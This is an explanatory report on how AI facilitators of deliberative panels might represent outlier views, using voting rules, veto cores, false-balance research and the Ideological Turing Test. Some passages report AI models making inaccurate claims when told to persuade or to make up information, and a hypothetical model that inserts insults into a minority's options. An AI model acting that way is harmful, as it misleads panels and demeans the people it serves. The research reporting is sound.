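Matching people to statements after seeing their ratings makes the result look somewhat better. The elaborate process also did only slightly better than asking GPT-4o for five representative statements. With that simpler method, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings.

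The researchers then looked for groups that the slate had left out, using the statements from GPT-4o's simpler attempt as alternatives. The largest group was five people who gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases and rated the statement they were matched with lower. They would have needed 20 people to claim a place on the slate. The slate was fair to them by this standard, but a politician who read it might not have learned that anyone wanted a total ban.

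Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a slate from opinions people had written, using Americans' answers to questions about protests. On divisive questions, picking the most approved opinions left at least as many people without any opinion they approved of as picking at random. Rules based on justified representation did much better, especially for slates of only two or three opinions. But the researchers point out that these rules can ignore a very novel, unpopular opinion.

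They also tested a rule that ignores how many people hold each view and is meant to spread the slate across the whole range of opinion. Even this rule might pass over the front-door objection. It treats two opinions as similar if the same people vote for and against them, so any two unpopular opinions count as similar, whatever their content. For example, if each panellist approved only of their own camp's statement, eight of the 12 members would reject both the trade statement and the front-door statement.

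### Statements of different lengths

A slate of four equal statements gives the objector either nothing or a quarter of the report. A sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, avoids this by letting statements differ in length. The organiser sets a limit of $B$ words for the whole slate, and each member in effect controls an equal share. A group $S$ can claim a statement of $c$ words if

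$$|S|\ge\left\lceil\frac{c\,n}{B}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

If the panellists share a 240-word report equally, each gets 20 words. The eight supporters get 160, the trade camp gets 60, and the objector gets 20, which is just enough for "One of us holds that the council only looks after the road, and so has no right to close it." The objector's original message is 45 words long, so the report would have to be 540 words to fit it within an equal share. The steelman is about 170 words and would require a report of more than 2,000.

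Under this version, a lone dissenter therefore has a claim to a sentence at most, and to less than that in a larger group. In one test, Boehmer and colleagues had their system summarise 41 people's comments on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 164 words, which left four words per person. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how well it suited the participants, the slate scored 3.54, against 3.06 for one from a single request to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also supplied these scores, by guessing what each participant would think.

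Boehmer and colleagues tie the space an opinion gets to the number of people who hold it, because they think equal space can mislead. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side would satisfy the ordinary form of justified representation, but they think people could see it as "highly misleading" because it gives both opinions the same space although one is nine times as common. Their balanced rule would give nine tenths of the words to the majority's opinion.

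This is a good objection to a report that prints a long steelman of the front-door message beside a line about each of the other camps, and never mentions how many people are in each. It is much weaker if the report gives the numbers. "Eight members" tells the council how common a view is more exactly than the length of a paragraph does, and the length can then depend on how much explanation the view needs. The nine people in the example may share a single reason, and repeating it until it fills nine tenths of the page would help nobody. (Equal space for a claim that is factually false raises further problems.)

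### Blocking a statement

A panel that wants to send the council a single statement cannot give each camp its own. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out what a minority could claim instead, which is the power to rule out some of the options in proportion to its size. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose using his idea to choose among statements that an AI has written. Suppose there are $m$ candidate statements and $n$ members. A group $T$ can block a statement if there is a set $S$ of other statements that everyone in $T$ prefers to it, and

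$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

A group of 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the candidate statements to it. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no group can block.

It follows that a group whose members agree on which statements are worst can block this many of them:

$$\left\lceil\frac{|T|\,m}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

For a panel of 12, this gives:

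| Members who agree | 12 candidates | 16 candidates | 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

The formula subtracts one so that at least one statement is always left. If each of 12 members could strike out one of 12 statements, they might strike out all of them. According to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), Moulin showed that no rule can give minorities more than proportional power without sometimes leaving the group with nothing.

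With 24 candidates, the lone objector can block only the one they rank last. To block a candidate, they must prefer more than 22 of the 24 to it, which means all 23 others. If 20 of the candidates support a closure, the objector could remove the worst of these, perhaps a statement that the panel's vote gives the council all the authority it needs, but the panel could still adopt any of the other 19.

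The veto can favour the winning side. When the 12 members ranked three options (close the street for good, close it for a trial summer, or leave it open), permanent closure won under the Schulze method, the voting rule in the Habermas Machine. With three options, a group needs at least five members to block the one it likes least. The four members who ranked permanent closure last are one short of blocking it, but the five keenest supporters of closure all ranked leaving the street open last, so they can block that option.

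Finding a statement in the core can be simple. With 13 candidates, each of the 12 members in turn removes the remaining statement they like least, and the one left at the end is in the core.

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) warns that protecting minorities as strongly as such vetoes do can considerably reduce the welfare of the group as a whole. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules that lets a designer choose how much majority power to give up. Dong and colleagues constructed a case in which nearly everyone accepts nearly all the options, but the veto core selects the only one that nobody accepts. In their version, members can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable.

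### Ninety-nine neutral statements and an insult

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. Minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group.

They imagine a model that usually writes neutral summaries but occasionally insults a minority. It produces 99 neutral statements and one insult. The members don't care which neutral statement wins, but slightly more than half prefer the insult to any of them. Since copies of a statement make no difference under the Schulze method, the 99 neutral statements count as one, and the insult beats it by a slim majority.

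The people whom the statement insults prefer 99% of the candidates to it, so under the veto core they can block it if they make up more than 1% of the members. One person on a panel of 12 is about 8%, so even a single insulted member could block it.

The example only works if the majority likes the insult, and an organiser could avoid the problem by telling the model not to write insults. But milder cases are more plausible. For example, the eight might slightly prefer a statement that calls opponents of the closure selfish.

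The protection also depends on such statements being rare. If 10 of the 100 candidates insulted the objector, the objector could block only eight, so whoever writes the candidates has a lot of power under this rule. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking members at random and having the model write a statement from each one's point of view. Of 24 such candidates, about 16 would represent supporters of the closure, six the trade camp and two the objector.

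### Tests on simulated voters

To test the rules in more ordinary cases, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini simulate 100 Americans on each of six political topics. The model wrote one statement for each person, then ranked all 100 statements as each person might. Each voting rule picked a winner based on only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements.

The researchers then calculated how far the winner was from the veto core of the full group. Their measure, the critical epsilon, is the smallest amount that they would have to add to the right-hand side of the blocking condition to stop any group from blocking the winner. Zero is ideal. The table gives averages in percentage points:

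| How the winner was chosen | Abortion | All six topics | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that finds the veto core of the sample | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.75 | 0.26 | – |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.47 | – |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | 3.37 | – |
| At random | 6.09 | 1.80 | 17.51 |
| A new statement by GPT, which saw the sample's statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.54 | 19.80 |

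The Schulze method did about ten times worse than the veto rule, but its average shortfall was only half a percentage point, or less than one person in a group of 100. The insult example shows that the method can fail a minority badly, but these results suggest that it rarely does so on ordinary political statements. An average this small could still include a few serious failures, and no real people took part. Choosing the statement with the most first choices, as many elections do, was worse than choosing at random.

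The bottom row matters more for AI facilitators. When GPT wrote a new statement for a politically mixed group, it did about as well as the Schulze method and beat it on two of the six topics. When all the voters were conservatives, its statements on abortion were slightly worse than a random choice. Chooi and colleagues had expected this kind of failure because developers train models to suit the general population. A facilitator that relies on its own judgment of what compromise is reasonable may therefore do badly when the whole group is unusual, whereas a rule based on what members say they dislike still works.

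### What numbers cannot justify

A facilitator could follow any of these rules fully and still leave out the argument that a caretaker is not allowed to give away a road. Proportional fairness does not require anyone to write a strong case for the lone objector. It gives them at most a sentence in a short report, or the power to strike out one candidate in 24.

Anyone who thinks the facilitator should write the strongest case for an outlier view needs a reason that does not depend on how many people hold it. Mill's reasons for hearing unpopular opinions would apply just as well if three members held the view, or none. Judged by numbers, the trade camp has the better claim to space, but the council will already have thought of parking and shops.

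Basing the duty on the value of the argument requires somebody to judge which arguments deserve the panel's time, and counting members is attractive largely because it avoids that judgement. An AI facilitator that picks out the worthwhile objections has more influence than one that only counts members. The dissenter also loses any special claim to space, because an objection that no member holds, such as the risk of slowing ambulances, might deserve it more.

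A member might also deserve more space because they have more at stake, regardless of how many people share their view and even if their argument is obvious. If one panellist's garage opened onto the high street, they would stand to lose much more than the others, but the proportional rules would give them the same twelfth of the space as everyone else.

A report can account for both the support for each view and the arguments behind it by treating them separately. It could state how many members hold each view, then explain each distinct argument once, at whatever length makes it clear.

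### Statements for and against

Oregon has used something close to this since 2010. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of randomly selected voters spends several days studying a statewide ballot measure and questioning campaigners and experts, then writes statements for the official pamphlet sent to registered voters. The panel can file one statement in favour of the measure and one against, each up to 250 words (Oregon Revised Statutes, *Citizen panel statements; preparation; inclusion in voters’ pamphlet; rules*, 2021). If a side has no supporters, the panel files the words "No panelist took this position", which implies that a single supporter is enough for a statement.

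In 2010 one panel considered Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. The Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) reproduces the panel's statement in favour, under the heading "Position taken by 3 of 24 panelists". Dividing 500 words between the two sides in proportion to their numbers would have given those three people about 62. Oregon let them use up to 250 and printed the number of supporters at the top, so that readers could see how little support the position had.

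This does not seem to have led readers to overrate the minority's case. According to *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2021), voters who read the statements generally found them helpful, learned more about the measures and became much less inclined to support Measure 73. But most voters did not know that the review existed and never read the statements.

Supporters and opponents who testified can also review the statements and send the panel comments before it files them, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*. This resembles prior approval, but the reviewers are campaigners rather than the panellists who hold the view.

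The format suits a question with two sides, but an outlier view can still disappear within one of them. Four members of the high-street panel oppose a permanent ban on cars, three because of trade and one as a matter of right. They would have to share one statement against the ban, and the three could outvote the fourth on what to put in it. According to a later description of the Oregon process held by the Oregon Legislature, the whole panel writes a joint statement and votes on its wording, which would give a lone dissenter even less control. A panel could avoid both problems by allowing a separate statement for each distinct reason, with the number of supporters at the top.

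### Minority reports

Dissenters can also write their own report. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that promotes citizens' juries, recommends that a jury adopt only decisions that 80% of its members support. Its *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* adds that a jury can record minority views and note them in its report. On a panel of 12, 80% means ten people, so the eight would need two others to recommend the closure. The trade camp could block it by sticking together, but the objector could not block it alone, so the note in the report matters more to the objector than the threshold does.

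A report by the dissenters can go further than a note. When an Irish parliamentary committee recommended changes to the country's constitutional ban on abortion, three members who opposed abortion refused to sign. They published a minority report soon after, according to The Irish Times' *New citizens assembly sought by three members of eighth committee*. In it, they attacked the committee's process as well as its conclusions and asked for a new citizens' assembly.

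An AI facilitator is unlikely to write anything like that about a discussion it has run. If the front-door objector thought that the panel should never have voted, or that the facilitator had steered the conversation, a steelman of their views on roads would leave out that complaint. They could include it in a minority report, where the dissenter chooses the subject as well as the wording.

The main practical limit is the number of participants. A council can easily read an extra page from one panellist, but 1,000 people with 250 words each would produce 250,000 words. A large consultation would have to group similar objections or select among them, which brings back the risk of losing the unusual ones.

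Writing a minority report also takes skill and time. The Irish dissenters were politicians used to arguing in public, while the objector may have one evening and no experience of writing for a council. An AI that took instructions only from the objector could help them write a statement headed "Position taken by 1 of 12 members".

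## Extreme, false and harmful views

The front-door objector's letter to the council is an easy case for an AI to help with, because the objection is odd but threatens nobody. Another lone member might want the same help with a false claim, or with a demand that the council keep some of their neighbours off the street. Anyone who wants a facilitator to strengthen outlier views has to decide whether it should strengthen these as well.

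### Four cases

Distance from the rest of the group is a poor guide, because people end up alone in a view for very different reasons. Each of these messages could come from a single panellist:

| Kind of view | Message |
|---|---|
| Unusual value judgement | "Nobody should be able to close a public road by a vote, whatever good it does." |
| Minority reading of uncertain evidence | "The survey says the parallel road can take the extra traffic. They counted the cars in August, when the schools are shut, so I don't believe it." |
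| False factual claim | "Exhaust fumes do people no harm, so cleaner air is no reason to close anything." |
| Call to harm or exclude people | "If you're getting rid of the cars, keep the people from the hostel out as well." |

No fact could settle what a majority may do with a road that belongs to everybody. The doubt about the survey may be right, and a new count in term time would help to test it. The claim about fumes is wrong, since decades of research link traffic pollution to heart and lung disease. The last message is about what the council should do to particular people, and one of the twelve panellists may live in the hostel.

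Many messages mix these kinds of view. The front-door objection, for example, is mainly a value judgement but misstates the law. The demand about the hostel may rest on a false belief about crime. A facilitator therefore has to classify each part of a message instead of labelling the whole message, or its author, as extreme.

A minority reading of the evidence is often hard to tell from a falsehood. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, asks journalists to distinguish real scientific debate from cases where a political claim conflicts with the evidence. In its example, news reports presented the US president's September 2025 warning about taking paracetamol in pregnancy and scientists' rebuttals as equally well supported. On the panel, it helps to ask why a member doubts the evidence. The member who distrusts the traffic survey names a flaw that anyone can check, while the member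 who thinks fumes are harmless gives no reason to doubt the research.

### False balance

Journalists faced this problem long before AI facilitators did. Many quote both sides to be fair, but when nearly all the evidence favours one side, this makes the two look more equal than they are, which critics call false balance. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* describes an example from local planning. Supporters of a proposed coal mine in Cumbria claimed in a legal case that the mine would have a neutral or even positive effect on the climate, which opened a debate that the evidence did not justify.

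One remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. He showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had answered one of four questions. On one question, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants saw only the percentages, and others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

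On questions where the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments thought there was less agreement and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists. Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each comment, which probably made them read more carefully.

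Printing the number of supporters beside each argument, and explaining each argument only once, may not be enough. The number helps, but a vivid argument can still make a view seem more widely shared than it is, and a steelman is more vivid than a one-line comment. The number of supporters also doesn't show whether a factual claim is true. Eleven residents on a panel who disagree with the twelfth about exhaust fumes are no more expert than the twelfth, so the report should say what medical experts think.

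A clear statement about the evidence seems to help. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and David Rapp found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The estimates did not fall among people who then read a statement on the weight of the evidence. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because everyone he compared had the correct percentages, so he measured the distortion that remained despite them.

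Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested other remedies. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly German students, watched a staged television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. Hearing someone attack the vaccine made them less willing to have it. A rebuttal reduced this effect, and a warning about false balance before the debate reduced it slightly. Inviting five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, made no reliable difference, and a report that answers the claim about fumes only with "eleven members disagree" would be relying on this same remedy.

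The correction should also appear next to the claim. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 207 Americans saw a chart showing that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. A week later, half of them saw a misleading petition against that conclusion. That half then estimated scientific agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% among those who had not seen the petition. A correct figure in the panel's briefing pack might likewise give only partial protection against a false claim in the final report.

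A facilitator should also avoid repeating the false claim. According to the Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’*, climate-sceptic claims seemed truer when people encountered them again, even to those who were very worried about climate change.

All this research concerns facts on which experts broadly agree. It gives no reason to play down the front-door objection, because experts have not established what a majority may fairly take from everyone else.

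### How persuasive AI arguments are

The comments in Koehler's experiments were a sentence or two long, whereas a facilitator that steelmans would present a full, skilfully written argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive such arguments are in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues.

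Most participants chatted with a model, but some read a 200-word argument, only slightly longer than the front-door steelman. Chatting was 41–52% more persuasive than reading, but the published figures imply that the text alone still moved opinion by about seven points on a 100-point scale. More than a third of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

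The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An organiser who limits the facilitator to checked facts may therefore lose little persuasiveness.

Telling models to pack in facts did not make all of them more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction slightly helped three of the four models in the first experiment but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. They also compared the models with real campaign videos. A chat raised support by 20 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to a state's residents, while a video raised it by 14. The chats were much longer than the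 videos, which lasted a minute at most, so the comparison somewhat favors the chats.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found little sign that true claims are much easier to argue for than false ones. If they were, a group could hear the best case for every view and let the truth win. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a model that argued for a particular answer. Arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident.

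The participants could not tell good advisers from bad ones by talking to them. When nobody told them the right answers, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38%. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%. The panel will get no such feedback before it reports to the council, so if a facilitator made the best case that the fumes are harmless, the other members might not recognize that it was wrong.

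A facilitator might also argue some sides better than others without anyone intending it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The models won more often when they defended the answer they had consistently given beforehand, but their arguments for the opposite answer were rated higher for quality. AI models picked the winners and rated the arguments, so people might react differently.

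A warning can reduce the influence of an AI's argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on participants' opinions by about half. One of the two experiments was about housing and zoning, which are close to the issues a council decides. But the warning did not depend on the quality of the argument, so it might weaken a good steelman as much as a bad one. Orchinik and Rand leave it to later research to find out how to make people more discerning instead of just more resistant.

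People in these experiments mostly encountered a one-sided argument alone, while the panel can discuss a steelman and answer it. Persuasion is also less worrying when readers can judge the reasons for themselves. If the front-door steelman changes someone's mind about majority rule, they have all the relevant considerations in front of them. But if the facilitator persuades someone that fumes are harmless, that person has had to trust its account of research they cannot check in an afternoon.

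### Exaggerating to gain weight

If a facilitator gives outliers extra help, people have a reason to pose as outliers. How much they can gain depends on how the facilitator combines opinions. Tessler and colleagues warn that rules that add up or compare the strength of people's preferences may reward members who overstate them. The earlier version of the Habermas Machine used such rules, including one that picked the statement that left the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

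That rule protects a real outlier, but one person can exploit it. Suppose the panel rates two statements from 1 to 7:

| Rating by | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eleven members | 6 | 4 |
| The twelfth, honestly | 5 | 6 |
| The twelfth, exaggerating | 1 | 6 |

With honest ratings, A wins because its lowest score is 5 and B's is 4. If the twelfth member pretends to hate A, its lowest score falls to 1 and B wins, although the other eleven members prefer A. Under a simple average, A would win in both cases, by 5.9 to 4.2 with honest ratings and by 5.6 to 4.2 with the false one. In the earlier Habermas Machine, a model predicted these ratings from members' written opinions, so members would have had to exaggerate those opinions instead.

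Rankings remove the reward for exaggerating how strongly one feels, because last place counts the same whether a member mildly dislikes a statement or detests it. But members can still gain by lying about the order. For instance, permanent closure won the panel's vote under the Schulze method, although the three cautious supporters had ranked a trial first, an open street second and permanent closure last. If they had falsely ranked the open street above the trial, it would have beaten both other options by 7 votes to 5, and they would have avoided the result they liked least.

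Changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing among three or more options from people's rankings sometimes rewards lying, unless one person dictates the result. To benefit from lying, members would need to know roughly how the others will vote, which is difficult when everyone writes in private. But Tessler and colleagues think people who use the Habermas Machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

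The machine treats members' opinions as sincere. Its designers recommend red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate a system, and research on how to detect or discourage insincere opinions. They also ask whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions were at stake. Minorities gained extra weight after writing critiques, which is encouraging if the critiques were honest, but a strategic member might write insincere ones to gain influence.

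Steelmanning creates a similar temptation even without voting. One of the three members who worry about trade could falsely claim to share the front-door objection, so that the facilitator writes a second good argument against the closure. Prior approval would not stop this, because the member would gladly approve the argument. Explaining each distinct argument only once would limit what allies gain by repeating one another. Asking members to defend their view in person would also make pretending harder, but it would somewhat disadvantage sincere members who are shy.

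### Whether to draw a line

People who want a cut-off fear that a facilitator will make bad views look respectable. A careless remark about fumes would become a well-organised paragraph in an official report, and readers might reasonably assume that somebody had checked it. Research on false balance supports this fear, at least for factual claims. In the hostel case, the argument would do harm even if it persuaded nobody, because the hostel resident on the panel would have to read an eloquent case for keeping them out of the town centre, written by a system that is supposed to help all twelve members take part as equals.

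Opponents of a cut-off worry about who sets it. A council that hopes to close the street would benefit if its facilitator classed awkward objections as misinformation. The model's developer might set the cut-off without knowing anything about the town. In discussing AI that brings better information into deliberation, Tessler and colleagues warn against "cooking the books" by unfairly silencing minorities or taking decisions out of people's hands.

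Opponents can also point to views that were once far outside the mainstream. A 2023 opinion piece in Healthy Debate, a Canadian health magazine, criticises false balance but accepts that contrarian views are important to science, and mentions plate tectonics. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912. When Mill asked Parliament to give women the vote in 1867, he lost by 196 votes to 73.

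These examples are a good reason not to suppress a view for being unusual. They do not show that every unusual view deserves a skilled advocate, because most scientific claims that experts once rejected were wrong. Wegener's idea of continental drift was accepted after new evidence from the sea floor supported it, and better writing could not have supplied that evidence. Women's suffrage was a question of value, and a facilitator has the least reason to defer to the majority on such questions.

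Leaving a false view out of the report is also bad for the person who holds it. Healthy Debate cites a study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which people who believed conspiracy theories thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. If the facilitator silently drops the claim about fumes, the member won't learn that it is wrong or that hardly any doctors share it, and may conclude that the council is hiding something.

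Mill made an exception to free speech for incitement. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he wrote that people should be free to say in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Whether an opinion is acceptable or dangerous can therefore depend on the setting. A newspaper column might fairly discuss a demand to exclude hostel residents, even if a facilitator should not develop that demand in front of a resident.

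### Rules between silence and advocacy

A facilitator doesn't have to choose between dropping a view and making the best case for it. One intermediate rule is to state the value behind a view and correct its facts. For the member who wrote about fumes, the report might read:

> One member thinks drivers' convenience matters more than cleaner air. The member also wrote that exhaust fumes do no harm, which is wrong. Research has linked them to heart and lung disease.

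This treats the value as a legitimate opinion without supporting the error. But the member never mentioned convenience, so the facilitator has guessed the value and should ask the member before printing it. If the member would support the closure if fumes were harmful, the correction answers the whole objection and the facilitator has no separate value to report.

The rule also works for the front-door objection. The report could state the strongest version of the argument about majorities, with the objector's approval, and add that the law lets councils ban vehicles from a street. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a law can be unfair. It also keeps readers from dismissing the whole objection over one legal mistake.

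Journalists covering a minority reading of uncertain evidence have a rule called weight-of-evidence reporting, under which they present both readings and say which one most experts accept. Koehler quotes versions from the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI's 2025 rule on giving positions attention in proportion to their support was similar. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* quotes Imundo and Rapp as saying that a strong statement of the evidence can still allow "for fringe voices to be heard".

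When few experts have studied a question, as with the parallel road, the facilitator can safely do more. It could make the strongest case against the August count, then give the surveyors' reply. If the member is right, the council will avoid an expensive mistake, and if not, the council can find out by counting the cars again.

A demand to exclude people from the street is harder to deal with. The facilitator could ask the member the reason for it and might learn that they are afraid to walk past the hostel at night. The council can help reduce that fear, for example with better lighting, and the facilitator could help the member explain it. But a report that mentioned only the lighting would change the member's conclusion and hide from the council that someone had asked it to exclude people. It would be more honest to report the demand in one plain sentence, with no argument for it. A threat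 of violence is a matter for the organiser, who has to protect the people threatened.

These rules work only if somebody classifies the message correctly, and a model may mistake an unfamiliar value for a false claim or a blunt complaint for an attack. The organiser can limit the damage by publishing the rules before the panel meets and having a person review any decision to correct or withhold something. The member who sent the message should be able to see and challenge that decision before the report goes out. The hostel resident should also have a say in how the report words the demand about them, since they have more to lose from it than the person who made it.

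## How to test whether a view has been represented faithfully

If the front-door objector complains that the report misstates their view and the organiser disagrees, they need a test to settle it. The test has to catch two errors: leaving out a view that a member holds, and including a view that no member holds. A facilitator that avoids one error may easily make the other.

### Coverage and validity

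Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a formula for each error. Let $H$ be the set of views that people hold and $M$ the set of views in the model's text:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}\qquad\qquad\text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

The vertical bars mean the number of views in a set, and $M\cap H$ contains the views in both sets. Coverage falls when the text leaves out a view, and validity falls when it includes one that nobody holds.

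Suppose the twelve panellists hold five distinct views between them. Some think a closure would make the street safer, clean the air or make room for market stalls. Others think it would hurt trade, and one thinks the council has no right to do it. Three possible reports would score as follows:

| Report | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions only safety | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Lists all five views and 15 that the model made up | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
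| Leaves out only the front-door objection | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

A report can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other, so a developer who publishes only one score has shown very little about how faithfully views are represented. The last report scores well on both, but the council would not learn from it that anyone had questioned its right to close the road. An organiser who cares about outlier views therefore needs to check how each view is represented, as well as the overall scores.

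Someone also has to decide when two passages express the same view. Wu and Bodhwani point out that evaluators should merge paraphrases before counting.

A steelman causes more trouble, because it reaches roughly the same conclusion as the original. If evaluators count whole views, the steelman of the front-door message matches the objection and gets full marks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) describes a finer method that splits people's answers into single, non-overlapping claims and checks how many a model's answer covers.

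The front-door message makes about five claims: the road is everybody's, the council only looks after it, the council therefore can't shut it, a vote can't change that, and nobody would vote on a front door. The steelman more or less repeats all five and adds five others, including that the council may set a speed limit and that someone independent should hear the case. Its coverage of the message is therefore 5/5, but its validity is 5/10.

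Another reader might count the claims differently, and a person should check any list a model draws up. In the *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests, language models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A model might have classified the objector's later concession, "You could shut it if everybody said yes", as support for the closure.

### The Ideological Turing Test

In the Ideological Turing Test, people who hold a view judge an account of it, whereas counting claims shows whether a text matches what somebody wrote. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the website Econlib (2011) after another economist, Paul Krugman, said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones.

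Caplan, a libertarian, suggested an experiment. He would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

This design requires a view that many people hold. The front-door objector doesn't have five allies to group with an impostor, and only the person who wrote the message is qualified to judge.

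The judges also shouldn't know who wrote what. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian reviews their own earlier attempt to argue like a liberal. More readers thought the attempt had failed than thought it had succeeded. The writer thinks this was partly because readers knew they were reading a libertarian and were on their guard.

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a blind version of the test, run in the UK on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. The 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic, each gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with these reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side the writers were on. Each reason was rated by ten people from each side.

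The researchers defined a pass in two ways. An impostor's reason passed the absolute test if a real holder of the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if the holder rated it at least as high as the average rating, rounded to the nearest point, that holders gave to reasons from their own side.

| Writers | Pretending to be | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
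| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of the vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of the vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had written, rating them 4.49 on average. Against that baseline, vegans did as well as anyone, though they seem to do badly under the absolute definition. A rating therefore means little until the same judges have rated a genuine statement of the view. On the panel, the organiser could ask the objector to rate a plain copy of their own message along with the AI's versions.

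Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that people might give rather than the best ones. They wanted to know whether people understand the range of reasons on the other side, so common reasons do well in their test. A steelman built on an unusual reason could fail the test, and so could an accurate account of someone whose reasons are unusual.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, shows a more serious weakness. In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. They randomly assigned half to write as members of the other party, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and earned money for correctly guessing which were real.

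The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when the statements were attributed to their own party, and confident readers were no more accurate. Yet the real and fake statements did differ. A statistical model told them apart about 70% of the time, and a later model did better.

People who hold a view may therefore accept a made-up account of it. This matters a great deal if the account is meant to describe what one particular member thinks, but hardly at all if it describes what Republicans in general think, because a convincing fake does that about as well as a real statement. Live questions of the kind Caplan wanted might have exposed more of the fakes, but neither study included them.

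### Asking people whether an AI's answer represents them

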